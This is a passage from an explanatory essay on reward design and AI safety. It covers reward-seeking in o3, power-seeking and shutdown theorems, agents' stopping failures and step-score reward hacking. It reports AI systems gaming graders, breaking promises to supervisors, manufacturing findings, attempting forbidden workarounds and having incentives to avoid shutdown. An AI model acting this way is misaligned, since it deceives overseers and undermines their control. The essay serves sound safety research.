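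Another repair is to base the reward on a comparison between two attempts at the same task. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for its results on models with a planted hidden behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. The researchers then had a judge choose the better of two investigations of the same model, which proved more robust, though they also had to include harmless models in the training to prevent false alarms. The best auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for a larger model without this training. The judge's choice is still a specified reward, so a later auditor might find ways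 to exploit it.

### Do trained agents pursue reward itself?

A planning agent that uses value iteration pursues the specified reward because the reward function is part of its calculation. By contrast, training uses the reward to adjust a neural network, but the finished network may contain nothing that represents reward. In 2022 Alex Turner argued on these grounds that reward is not the optimisation target, and that a model can reliably do what earns high reward even if reward plays no part in its calculations. For instance, a coding model might skip difficult tests out of habit, only because training reinforced it.

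*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal there, even though its training reward was correct. In a 2022 experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level during training. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both habits earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not determine which one the agent would learn. A perfect reward function is therefore not enough if the training situations don't separate the intended goal from others that usually go with it.

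A capable language model may know that it is in training, and may learn to work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model that skips tests out of habit is hacking without seeking reward, while a reward-seeker may never hack if it thinks the grader rewards honest work. In one of the paper's examples, a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, but the request came with stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

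A single answer like this is weak evidence, because a model may also suspect a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed instead of telling it something in the prompt. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks, according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy received the reverse. If f is one of the two styles, the measure is

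gap = (how often copy 1 uses f, believing that the grader prefers f) − (how often copy 2 uses f, believing that users prefer f).

The method requires a conflict between grader and users, because without one, a model might adopt the grader's style after inferring that users like it too. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the largest gaps favoured that party each time.

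They then applied it to versions of o3 from different stages of the run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader over users or the developer grew during training. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed relatively little, so the model hadn't just become more obedient to everyone.

Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to complete the task.

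| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. The documents mainly made it honest when they said that honesty would be rewarded. This suggests that its honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward, which is worrying if it needs to stay honest when nobody is grading.

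The experiment shows that beliefs about the grader changed the model's behaviour, which lists of observed hacks can't show. It doesn't show whether the model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, because both would produce the same gap. It also tested only versions of one model on a narrow range of tasks, and the size of the trend varied between tests. The researchers can't rule out that some other difference between the two sets of documents affected the results.

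Measurements inside models provide similar evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of grader awareness, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Awareness of a grader doesn't by itself show that a model is trying to satisfy it, but the second result suggests that the model was using information about the grader.

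The effect may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It was trained differently from o3, so this doesn't refute the original result. It does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though Turner's argument doesn't rule out that it sometimes does. The useful question is which kinds of training make reward-seeking more likely.

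### Which habits does training strengthen?

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict which behaviours reinforcement learning will amplify. The prediction is based on how common a behaviour is before this training and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The odds of the behaviour grow at a rate that depends on this reward advantage. If the advantage stayed constant, a behaviour would take as long to go from 1% of attempts to 50% as from 50% to 99%. A related equation, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The method also predicted whether changing the reward function would strengthen or suppress a given misbehaviour.

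Training can't reinforce a behaviour that never occurs, however much reward it would earn. This fits the results in Island Navigation, where most models hardly ever reached the goal, so there was little success to reinforce. A developer could therefore look for rare hacks before training and estimate which will become more common, but only among the hacks that somebody thought to measure.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to traits such as reward-seeking. It describes mathematically how different training pressures make a trait more or less common, and predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks. If a developer divides training equally among 100 tasks, a trick that works on only one task is reinforced in at most one episode out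 of 100, but working out what the grader checks could help on all 100 tasks.

*Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it starts out very rare. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor. Neither this model nor the o3 result establishes that variety made o3 favour its grader, since the o3 study compared stages of one run and didn't vary the mix of tasks.

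Varied training is the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation. Moving the coin around, for example, teaches an agent that running right isn't enough. But an agent that looks for whatever earns reward will find the coin wherever it is, so this training doesn't penalise it. If the prediction is right, more varied training could therefore reduce the kind of goal misgeneralisation seen with the coin while making reward-seeking more common.

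## Is a goal that can be completed safer than a reward that accumulates?

The main argument that goal-directed designs are safer is that a finished task leaves the agent no reason to continue, gather resources or avoid shutdown. Once a robot whose goal is to deliver one cup of coffee has done so, further actions add nothing to its return and shutdown takes nothing away. A robot with an endless task never reaches this point, because it always has more reward to earn.

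### What shutdown is worth to the office robot

Whether an accumulating reward favours staying on depends on how the designer treats the time after shutdown. Suppose the office robot gets a reward of −2 per step while it works, and γ = 0.99.

| How the reward treats shutdown | Return from working | Return from shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing counts afterwards | −200 | 0 |
| Nothing counts afterwards, and each working step gets 9 more | 700 | 0 |
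| The state of the office still counts | −200 | −900 |

In the first row, the best policy is to shut down at once, for the same reason that the robot in the maze headed for the hole. Adding 9 to the reward for each working step reverses that choice. The third row assumes that nobody else does the robot's chores, so if it shuts down, everything in the office is soon as bad as it can be, at −9 per step. This gives the robot a reason to stay on.

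### What holds for most reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines which policies are best for most reward functions. It considers every way of rearranging the rewards among the states. For example, a robot might be able to settle in any of five rooms or shut down for good, with a different reward for each of these six states. If it maximises average reward, it ends up in the state with the highest reward. That state is shutdown in one sixth of the rearrangements, so the best policy stays on in the other five sixths.

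Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a state as its ability to collect future reward, averaged over possible reward functions:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down for good has a power of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, and an agent with nine states, all one step apart, has a power of 9/10.

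The general theorems require certain symmetries in the environment. They establish that one action tends to be better than another at every discount factor only if the courses of events available after the better action include a copy of those available after the other, with some pairs of states swapped. The agent must also have no other way to reach the states involved. Turner and colleagues concede that these conditions are hard to satisfy.

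The conditions are weaker for average reward, because only the patterns the agent can repeat forever have to match. The larger set of patterns must contain a copy of the smaller one, and neither may share states with the agent's other useful patterns. Shutdown is a single state that repeats forever, so any other state where the agent can stay forever is a copy of it. If there are at least two such states, more rearrangements favour staying on than shutting down.

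The shutdown result therefore concerns average reward. For discount factors just below 1, the paper proves only that actions which gain power under average reward still gain power. It does not establish which policies are best, and leaves that question to future work. For a single reward function, any discount factor above the critical one described earlier settles that question, but no discount factor is high enough for every reward function.

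Keeping options open can also be harmless or even useful. The same theory suggests that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it straight away, because breaking it removes options.

The theorem applies to completable goals too. A reward of 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else specifies the goal of reaching that state, and moving the 1 to each state in turn gives one goal per state. For five of the six goals in the example, the robot has to stay on until it reaches the goal state. The agent stops having a reason to avoid shutdown only once it has completed its goal. If a robot has a 90% chance of delivering the coffee and somebody switches it off in the hallway, that chance drops to zero.

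### Do the theorems apply to trained agents?

These results apply to optimal policies in finite, fully observable MDPs. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable, that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that designers try to write good rewards instead of picking them at random. They still expect the main conclusions to generalise.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that agents act optimally. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death is best in two of them and survival in four, because swapping death's value with that of either fruit turns each arrangement that favours death into one that favours survival.

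The proof requires only that changing a parameter, such as a reward function, can redirect the agent's choice in this way. Turner and Tadepalli call such a decision-maker *retargetable*. This excludes an agent that always goes to the ghost, whatever its parameters, but an agent that picks an outcome at random meets their condition. It survives two times in three because two of the three outcomes involve survival. The theorem is therefore very general, but an agent can tend to survive without having anything like a motive to do so.

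Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, connect the theory to training. Many goals fit the rewards an agent received in training equally well, but they may lead to different actions in a new situation where the agent can shut down. They argue that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in that situation, because a goal that fits the training rewards can be changed to favour staying on and still fit them. The argument assumes that training gives the agent a goal, which is uncertain for the reasons given in the discussion of reward-seeking.

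Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting rearrangements at all. A designer could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. Thorstad calls this network Dreamland. With five rooms and twenty Dreamland states, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 20 of every 25 rearrangements, so most reward functions now favour it. Either this simple trick solves the problem, or a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

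Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's rewards reveals little about how the agent could easily have turned out. For example, a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values reversed. Finally, avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking power away from humanity, the danger that such theorems are often meant to establish. Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney argues that power is a useful means to many ends, but that this is more likely to predict an agent's behaviour when the agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

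The Dreamland objection seems right about the counting, but it doesn't affect the calculations for the office robot, which use one particular reward function and don't count alternatives. For a designer who has already written a reward, calculating what shutdown is worth under that reward is more useful than asking what most rewards would favour.

### Does a goal make the agent stop?

A bare goal condition doesn't constrain how the agent reaches the goal. Thorstad quotes an example from Stuart Russell, in which a future system has the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and induces tumours in every living person to test its drugs. This goal can be completed, but the system causes the harm before completing it. Thorstad replies that language models understand such instructions better than that, and reports that GPT-4o rejected the plan when asked. This is some evidence about how models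 interpret a request, but weaker evidence about what an agent does after training on a reward, as the coding agents that exploited their tests show.

Uncertainty causes a different problem. In one variant of the office that Boutilier and colleagues describe, the robot can check the mailbox only with a faulty sensor. When mail is there, the sensor misses it 8% of the time, and when the box is empty, it reports mail 5% of the time. Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability that mail is waiting, and none arrives while it checks. If the sensor's errors are independent, successive "no mail" readings reduce the probability to about 2.1%, then 0.18%, then 0.015%, but never to zero.

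If looking carries no penalty and the robot collects any mail it finds, each additional look makes it slightly more likely that the box is empty. Boutilier and colleagues note that when an agent can't fully observe the state, the plan most likely to reach the goal may be infinitely long.

Nick Bostrom made the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014) about a powerful AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It could never be completely certain of the number, so it might keep counting, using ever more resources. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom fills a cauldron. If the broom scores 1 when the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, pouring in more water keeps raising the probability that the cauldron is full. Shutdown would lower that probability, so the broom also has a reason to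 avoid being shut down.

An example shows what makes such an agent stop. The agent is 99% sure it has succeeded, and success is worth 1. Each further check, including any correction it leads to, halves the remaining doubt.

| Checks so far | Remaining doubt | Gain from one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.00125 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.000625 |

If checks carry no penalty, the agent never stops checking. With a penalty of 0.001 per check, it stops after three, because the fourth would gain only 0.000625. If the designer asks only for a 99% probability of success, the agent stops at once.

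The example also shows how much less an agent loses from shutdown when its goal can be completed. With a penalty of 0.001 per check, the three checks gain 0.00875 and incur 0.003 in penalties, so shutdown before the first check loses 0.00575, or less than 0.6% of the value of success. An agent with an endless positive reward would lose all the reward it could still receive. But a maximising agent with a completable goal will still avoid shutdown to gain 0.00575 if doing so carries no penalty.

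How long the agent keeps checking depends on how quickly its doubt shrinks. If the value of success rises from 1 to 1,000, the agent makes 13 checks instead of three. If progress slows down, so that the doubt after n checks is 1% divided by n + 1, the same increase in value raises the number of checks from two to 99.

### Asking for a high enough probability

Boutilier and colleagues describe a form of planning that Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld introduced in 1995. The designer supplies the goal states and a threshold τ, and the planner looks for any plan that reaches the goal with probability at least τ. Accepting any option that is good enough, instead of looking for the best one, is called *satisficing*.

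A threshold removes the need for endless checking but still permits it. If τ is 99%, the agent can satisfy it by stopping now, by checking a million times, or by taking over the mailroom and guarding the box. All three plans are equally acceptable under the specification. A planner that tries short plans first will probably find a modest one, but that safety depends on its search order and may disappear when somebody installs a different planner.

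Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also covers satisficers. In the Pac-Man example, a satisficer might choose at random among the outcomes worth at least 5. Death meets that threshold in four of the six arrangements, and the agent then chooses it half the time. Over all six, it chooses death one time in three, the same rate as the maximiser.

A designer can set the threshold too high. A threshold of 99.99% requires seven checks in the halving example. If no plan can reach the threshold, the planner has nothing to return. For plans without observations, Boutilier and colleagues report that no algorithm can always determine whether a good enough plan exists. A planner can be guaranteed to find one eventually if it exists, but otherwise the planner may search forever. The planning is then endless, even though the goal was meant to prevent endless plans. The practical remedy is a time limit on the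 search.

### Charging for actions

Costs give the agent a positive reason to stop, which a threshold doesn't, but they also reward rushing. If each check costs 0.01, the agent skips even the first one, although that check would halve the risk of failure. The earlier choice between a quick policy and a careful one showed the same effect over a whole task.

A cost per action also ignores how drastic each action is. Suppose the robot could dismantle the mailbox in one action and remove all doubt about what is inside. This gains 0.01 and costs 0.001, for a net gain of 0.009. The three gentle checks gain only 0.00575 after costs, so the robot dismantles the mailbox. To prevent this, the designer has to anticipate the damage and include it in the cost.

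### Choosing at random from good plans

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. The designer supplies a base distribution, such as the plans a trusted person might choose and how likely each one is. A quantilizer with setting q ranks these plans by expected utility, keeps the best ones whose probabilities add up to q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to those probabilities.

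No plan can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. It follows that, for any kind of harm measured by a number that is never negative,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution.

The designer can use this bound without knowing what the harm is, so it is attractive when a goal condition leaves something out. Suppose one in 10,000 plans drawn from the base distribution is disastrous, and the plans' probabilities of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

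| q | Average probability of success | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 99.95% | 10% |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average success rate by 4.5 percentage points but allows ten times as much risk. The quantilizer also can't be relied on to choose the best plan, even if that plan is harmless, because it picks at random from the plans it keeps.

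How much safety the guarantee provides depends on the base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers quantilizers with a uniform base, in which every possible plan is equally likely. Such a base may contain many dangerous plans that no trusted person would choose. Repeated use also weakens the bound. If the robot quantilizes ten successive choices separately with q = 0.5, a particular sequence can become up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing the whole plan once avoids this, but the designer then needs a base distribution over whole plans.

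### Agents that misjudge when they are done

Thresholds and costs both rely on the agent's estimate of whether it has succeeded. In software agents built on language models, this estimate often determines when the work ends. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examined the documentation of several programs that run such loops. Many of these programs stop when the model gives a final answer or a response that doesn't call a tool, sometimes with a limit on steps as a backup. Under such a rule, 45.5% of runs stalled because the model wrote a message when it should have acted.

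Agents can stop too late or too early. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a *termination miss* as continuing to act after giving the final answer, and *premature termination* as stopping before the output meets the required conditions. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), agents most often stalled by going idle as if they had finished. The supervising program restarted the work if required results were missing.

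Reaching a goal and recognising that one has reached it are separate abilities. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites a study of agents acting in physical or simulated surroundings, in which systems that reached the goal about equally often differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in measured success. Some reached the goal without reporting it, and others reported success without reaching it. *Bounded Loops* proposes using a separate check that the agent can't alter to determine whether the goal has been reached, though somebody still has to measure how often that check accepts unfinished work.

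In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) compared ways of judging an agent's progress. Their agent edited a website to increase sign-ups, which a simulator calculated from the site's features. The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes had no effect or did harm. When the loop accepted the agent's own verdict, average sign-ups peaked at 95.0 and then fell to 76.7. When a stronger model judged the changes without seeing the sign-up figures, the average finished at 86.7. When the loop accepted a change only if the simulator showed an increase, it finished at 113.0.

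This loop's rule excluded every harmful change, so its results could not get worse. Each condition also had only three runs. Measured sign-ups were an imperfect objective. They rose when the agent removed email verification, a change the judging model had rejected because it would let in unverified users.

Park and Choi also tried a task that could be completed, in which a page had to meet five visible requirements. The agent kept polishing the text after meeting all five. The judging model correctly rejected these edits, so it could recognise completion when it was shown the evidence. But the experiment ran for a fixed six cycles, so we don't know whether the agent would have continued without being prompted.

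Stopping is harder when the agent can't reach the goal. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software repair tasks that they could normally attempt, then introduced faults such as a source folder the agent couldn't edit. The agent needed outside help for six of the twelve faults. Agents had enough evidence that they needed help after about 7.5 steps on average, but then made 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued to the limit of 80 steps. They could have ended the task earlier and reported that the result was unverified.

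Giving agents a tool for requesting human help, with instructions for using it, reduced the share of runs that reached the limit to 6.7% and the extra calls to 17.5. It also made some agents stop too early. In ten runs, the agent asked for help and left no repair, even though the fault would have cleared after two failed attempts.

Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence to training that rewards completion. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the training, and the models differed greatly. Neither of the two GPT-5.6 models reached the limit on the faults that needed outside help, while Kimi K2.5 did in at least 73% of its runs without the new tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the tool. Adding a program that pointed out the accumulated evidence raised that model's requests for help from 16.3% to 42.5% on a separate set of tasks. When a request got the fault cleared, the agent could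 resume, and successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

Engineers therefore don't rely on the goal alone to end a loop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five exit conditions: a verified goal, a maximum number of steps, an exhausted budget, a lack of progress and an unrecoverable error. Only the verified goal counts as success. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) warns that a loop with no stopping rule, no check for lack of progress and no budget limit can keep working on an unsolvable problem until the money runs out.

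A step limit works even if the agent misjudges its progress, as long as the agent can't change the limit. But a limit generous enough for ordinary work leaves a blocked agent with many steps to use. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 98.5% of runs without a lasting fault finished within 80 steps. A blocked agent typically had about 72 steps left after it had enough evidence to stop. Some agents used those steps to try forbidden workarounds, and every attempt the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

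## Is it safer to reward each step than the result?

An agent that stops at the right moment may still have reached its goal in a way nobody wanted, and a reward for the result doesn't depend on how the agent got there. A process-based reward can give a bad step a low score even if that step leads to a good result.

Paul Christiano proposed an early version of this idea in 2014. An *approval-directed agent* takes the action that its overseer would rate highest, instead of the action with the best predicted outcome. Suppose the office robot could disconnect the button that its user presses to ask for coffee. Without new requests, the robot would never again receive the penalty of 3 per step, so a robot that maximises return would disconnect the button. An approval-directed robot would do so only if its overseer approved.

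In 2022, Uesato and colleagues applied step-by-step feedback to language models solving school arithmetic problems. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues studied the method further and built PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments on whether each step of a mathematical solution was correct.

### Better learning and safer behaviour

Designers reward steps for two reasons. One is to help the agent learn. If a solution goes wrong at the fourteenth of twenty steps, scoring only the final answer marks all twenty steps as failures, while scoring each step can show where the mistake is. The other reason is safety. An overseer who checks each step can object to a method that would earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the test.

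Rewarding steps can help an agent learn without making it safer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary training credits earlier steps for later rewards, even when the designer scores every step. If the designer also rewards the result, the agent learns steps that look good and lead to a high final reward. Those steps may include a hack that the overseer can't recognise.

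Step scores work well for choosing between finished solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a scoring model on PRM800K and had it pick one of 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Its choice was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single attempt. The model that wrote the answers had not been trained on these scores. Once it is, it can learn which kinds of steps the scoring model overrates.

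### Adding up the scores

Training on step scores usually means adding them up like any other reward, which can let a long, empty response outscore a good one. Suppose a response has ten filler steps, each scored 0.5, and a correct solution has three steps, each scored 0.9. The filler totals 5 and the solution only 2.7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 3.26 and 2.44, so the filler still scores higher.

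Averaging would put the correct solution ahead, but high scores on easy steps could outweigh a low score on a wrong one. A solution with nine easy steps scored at 0.9 each and one wrong step scored at 0.1 averages 0.82, which beats a sound solution whose steps all score 0.8. Taking the minimum step score ranks the correct solution first in both cases, by 0.9 to 0.5 in the first and 0.8 to 0.1 in the second. This suits mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate everything that follows.

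Cheng and colleagues show the problem in a real nine-step response, in which the model spends three steps thinking about the problem and six trying to solve it. The scoring model gives negative scores to the wrong steps. With summation, the credit for a step is its own score plus all later scores. With the minimum, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get 0.

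| Step | Score | Credit with summation | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

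Summing the step rewards makes the thinking steps more likely and the solving steps less likely, including the correct fourth step. If the model stopped after step 3, its total reward would rise from 2.54 to 2.71, even though the response would contain no solution. Using the minimum step reward discourages the whole attempt up to its worst step, much as a reward for the final answer would.

In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version of the minimum. They multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), so low scores count most. As T approaches 0, all the weight moves to the worst step. They used T = 0.1 in training.

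Taking the minimum doesn't ensure that the response contains an answer. The three thinking steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, which is also higher than −0.70.

### Three ways to cheat a step scorer

Cheng and colleagues observed three kinds of reward hacking when they trained models on step scores:

- The model thinks about the problem without solving it, which summation encourages.
- The model puts everything into one enormous step. This happened when the training method compared responses in a way that penalised those with more steps.
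- The model writes "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The scoring model reads from left to right and gives these a high score because it can't tell that no solution will follow.

With summation, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, below the 39.5% the model scored before training. This happened even when the researchers also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. Using the minimum worked much better. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for three versions of the open model Qwen2.5.

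| Reward used in training | 7B | Math-1.5B | Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 33.5 | 39.5 |
| Final answers only | 43.8 | 40.6 | 48.3 |
| Step scores only, with the minimum | 45.6 | 40.3 | 49.3 |
| Step scores, plus final answers on a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 43.3 | 53.3 |

Models trained on step scores alone reached about the same accuracy as models trained on final answers alone, with only about 30% as many training steps. This is good evidence that step scores speed up learning. The advantage of combining both rewards is less certain for Math-7B, because almost all of it comes from one benchmark. On the other four, the combined method averages 46.0%, versus 45.4% for step scores alone and 45.3% for final answers alone. The combined method also leads on those four benchmarks for the other two models.

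The researchers reported the best version saved during each run, so the table also leaves out what happened later. Every run that used step scores alone eventually led to reward hacking of the "Happy Birthday" kind. In one run that used the minimum, the hacking began at training step 270, and step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

Also rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this, but an answer checker can reward bad responses too. In a run that used both rewards and gave the step scores double weight, the model began to write long, repetitive responses that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

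### Careful work that never gets finished

Mathematical solutions are short compared with the work of many software agents, which may take dozens of steps before anyone can judge the result. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (October 2026) trained a model to edit film trailers. They made 797 tasks from 49 films, ranging from choosing suitable shots, the easiest, to adding sound and transitions to a rough version of the trailer, the hardest, which they called Fine Cut.

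One language model scored each turn during training. The result got a separate score, which came from a program, a different language model or both, depending on the task. The training method compared several attempts at the same task. If A(result) and A(step) measure how far the result and the current turn score above the other attempts, the credit for that turn was

A(result) + λ × A(step).

The researchers tried a fixed λ of 0.5, and a λ that started at 0.5 and fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. Scores run from 0 to 1.

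| Reward used in training | Choosing shots | Fine Cut | All tasks | Runs cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.657 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Result only | 0.821 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Result and steps, fixed λ | 0.482 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Result and steps, λ falling to zero | 0.804 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With a fixed λ, step scores kept rising after update 30 while result scores fell. The agent learned to inspect more images, reason at greater length and correct itself more often, all of which raised its step scores. It made 166 tool calls per run, compared with 52 for the agent trained on results alone, and often ran out of budget before submitting anything. When choosing shots, it did about as well as an agent that selects every shot, which would score 0.478.

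These step scores were probably reasonable judgments of single turns. Looking at one more image is usually sensible, and a scorer given only the turns so far can't detect that the agent will never finish.

The step scores still helped with Fine Cut at a fixed λ. In the untrained model's attempts, good and bad turns were much more mixed on this task than on the others. Step scores can separate the good turns from the bad, whereas a reward for the result gives every turn in an attempt the same credit and so reinforces the bad turns in a successful attempt.

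Reducing λ to zero kept most of the early benefit and gave the best overall result, but Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce it after seeing where the fixed-λ run began to fail. A designer with a new task would have to watch for the same divergence, which requires a reliable score for the result.

### Step scores calculated from results

A designer doesn't always need a separate model to score steps. GRPO, a common training method, generates several attempts at a problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that this method already gives credit to individual steps, even if the designer rewards only results.

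Suppose a model makes six attempts. Three share the same opening and earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the other three earn 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.5. Leaving out a scaling factor, GRPO adjusts the shared opening by +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, a total of +0.5. The total would be the same if a designer scored the opening itself at ⅔, the average of its three attempts, because ⅔ is ⅙ above the group's average and three adjustments of ⅙ add up to 0.5.

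The proof assumes that training updates the model once per batch of attempts and that every word or word fragment counts equally. If no attempts share an opening, the hidden step scores are no different from a reward for the result, but Sullivan and Koller found that shared openings were common in practice. Without a separate step scorer, their modified version of GRPO trained about twice as fast and did better on reasoning tests.

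This finding undermines one argument for separate step scorers, that rewards for results can't assign credit within an attempt, but it doesn't make those rewards safer. If an opening sets up a hack that later earns a high reward, the attempts that share that opening earn high rewards, so the opening gets a high step score. For safety, the source of a step score therefore matters more than how finely it divides the credit.

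### Rewarding only the current step

MONA (*myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*) is a training method that stops later rewards from influencing earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed it to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high return by taking at least two steps, each of which is necessary.

Ordinary training looks for the action a in state s that maximises

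r(s, a) + the expected discounted reward from all later steps.

MONA looks for the action that maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

Here r is the immediate reward, and approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The agent ignores future rewards, as if its discount factor were 0, but the overseer can still look ahead. For instance, if the overseer gives the office robot an approval of 1 for heading to the coffee room and 0 for standing still, the robot learns to fetch coffee, although its immediate reward is −3 either way.

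The overseer has to judge each action without seeing what it leads to. Apart from this, MONA needs little change to existing training software. The designer records the agent's attempts as usual, splits each into single steps and treats every step as a complete task with its own reward.

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the agent's incentives with a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could gain reward by controlling it. For this to be possible, a path of arrows must run from the agent's action through that thing to a reward the agent is maximising. In ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and the agent is maximising all later rewards, so it has an incentive to control every later state and reward.

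Under MONA, the agent's objective includes only its immediate reward and the approval it receives, and later states affect neither. The theorem implies that the agent has an incentive to control its immediate situation, its immediate reward and its approval, but nothing later. For example, it has no reason to tamper with a sensor now to collect reward tomorrow.

The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. Also, the theorem describes what training rewards, and the trained model may behave differently. A model might find a long-term hack by chance, or keep bad habits from earlier training. Richard Ngo questioned short-sighted training in 2020, partly because a model might learn to plan ahead internally even if its training never rewards this.

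### Tests that are too easy

In Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives a programming problem, writes ten tests for it and then writes code that should pass them. Another model scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The code's score depends on how many of the ten tests it passes, with a small penalty for length.

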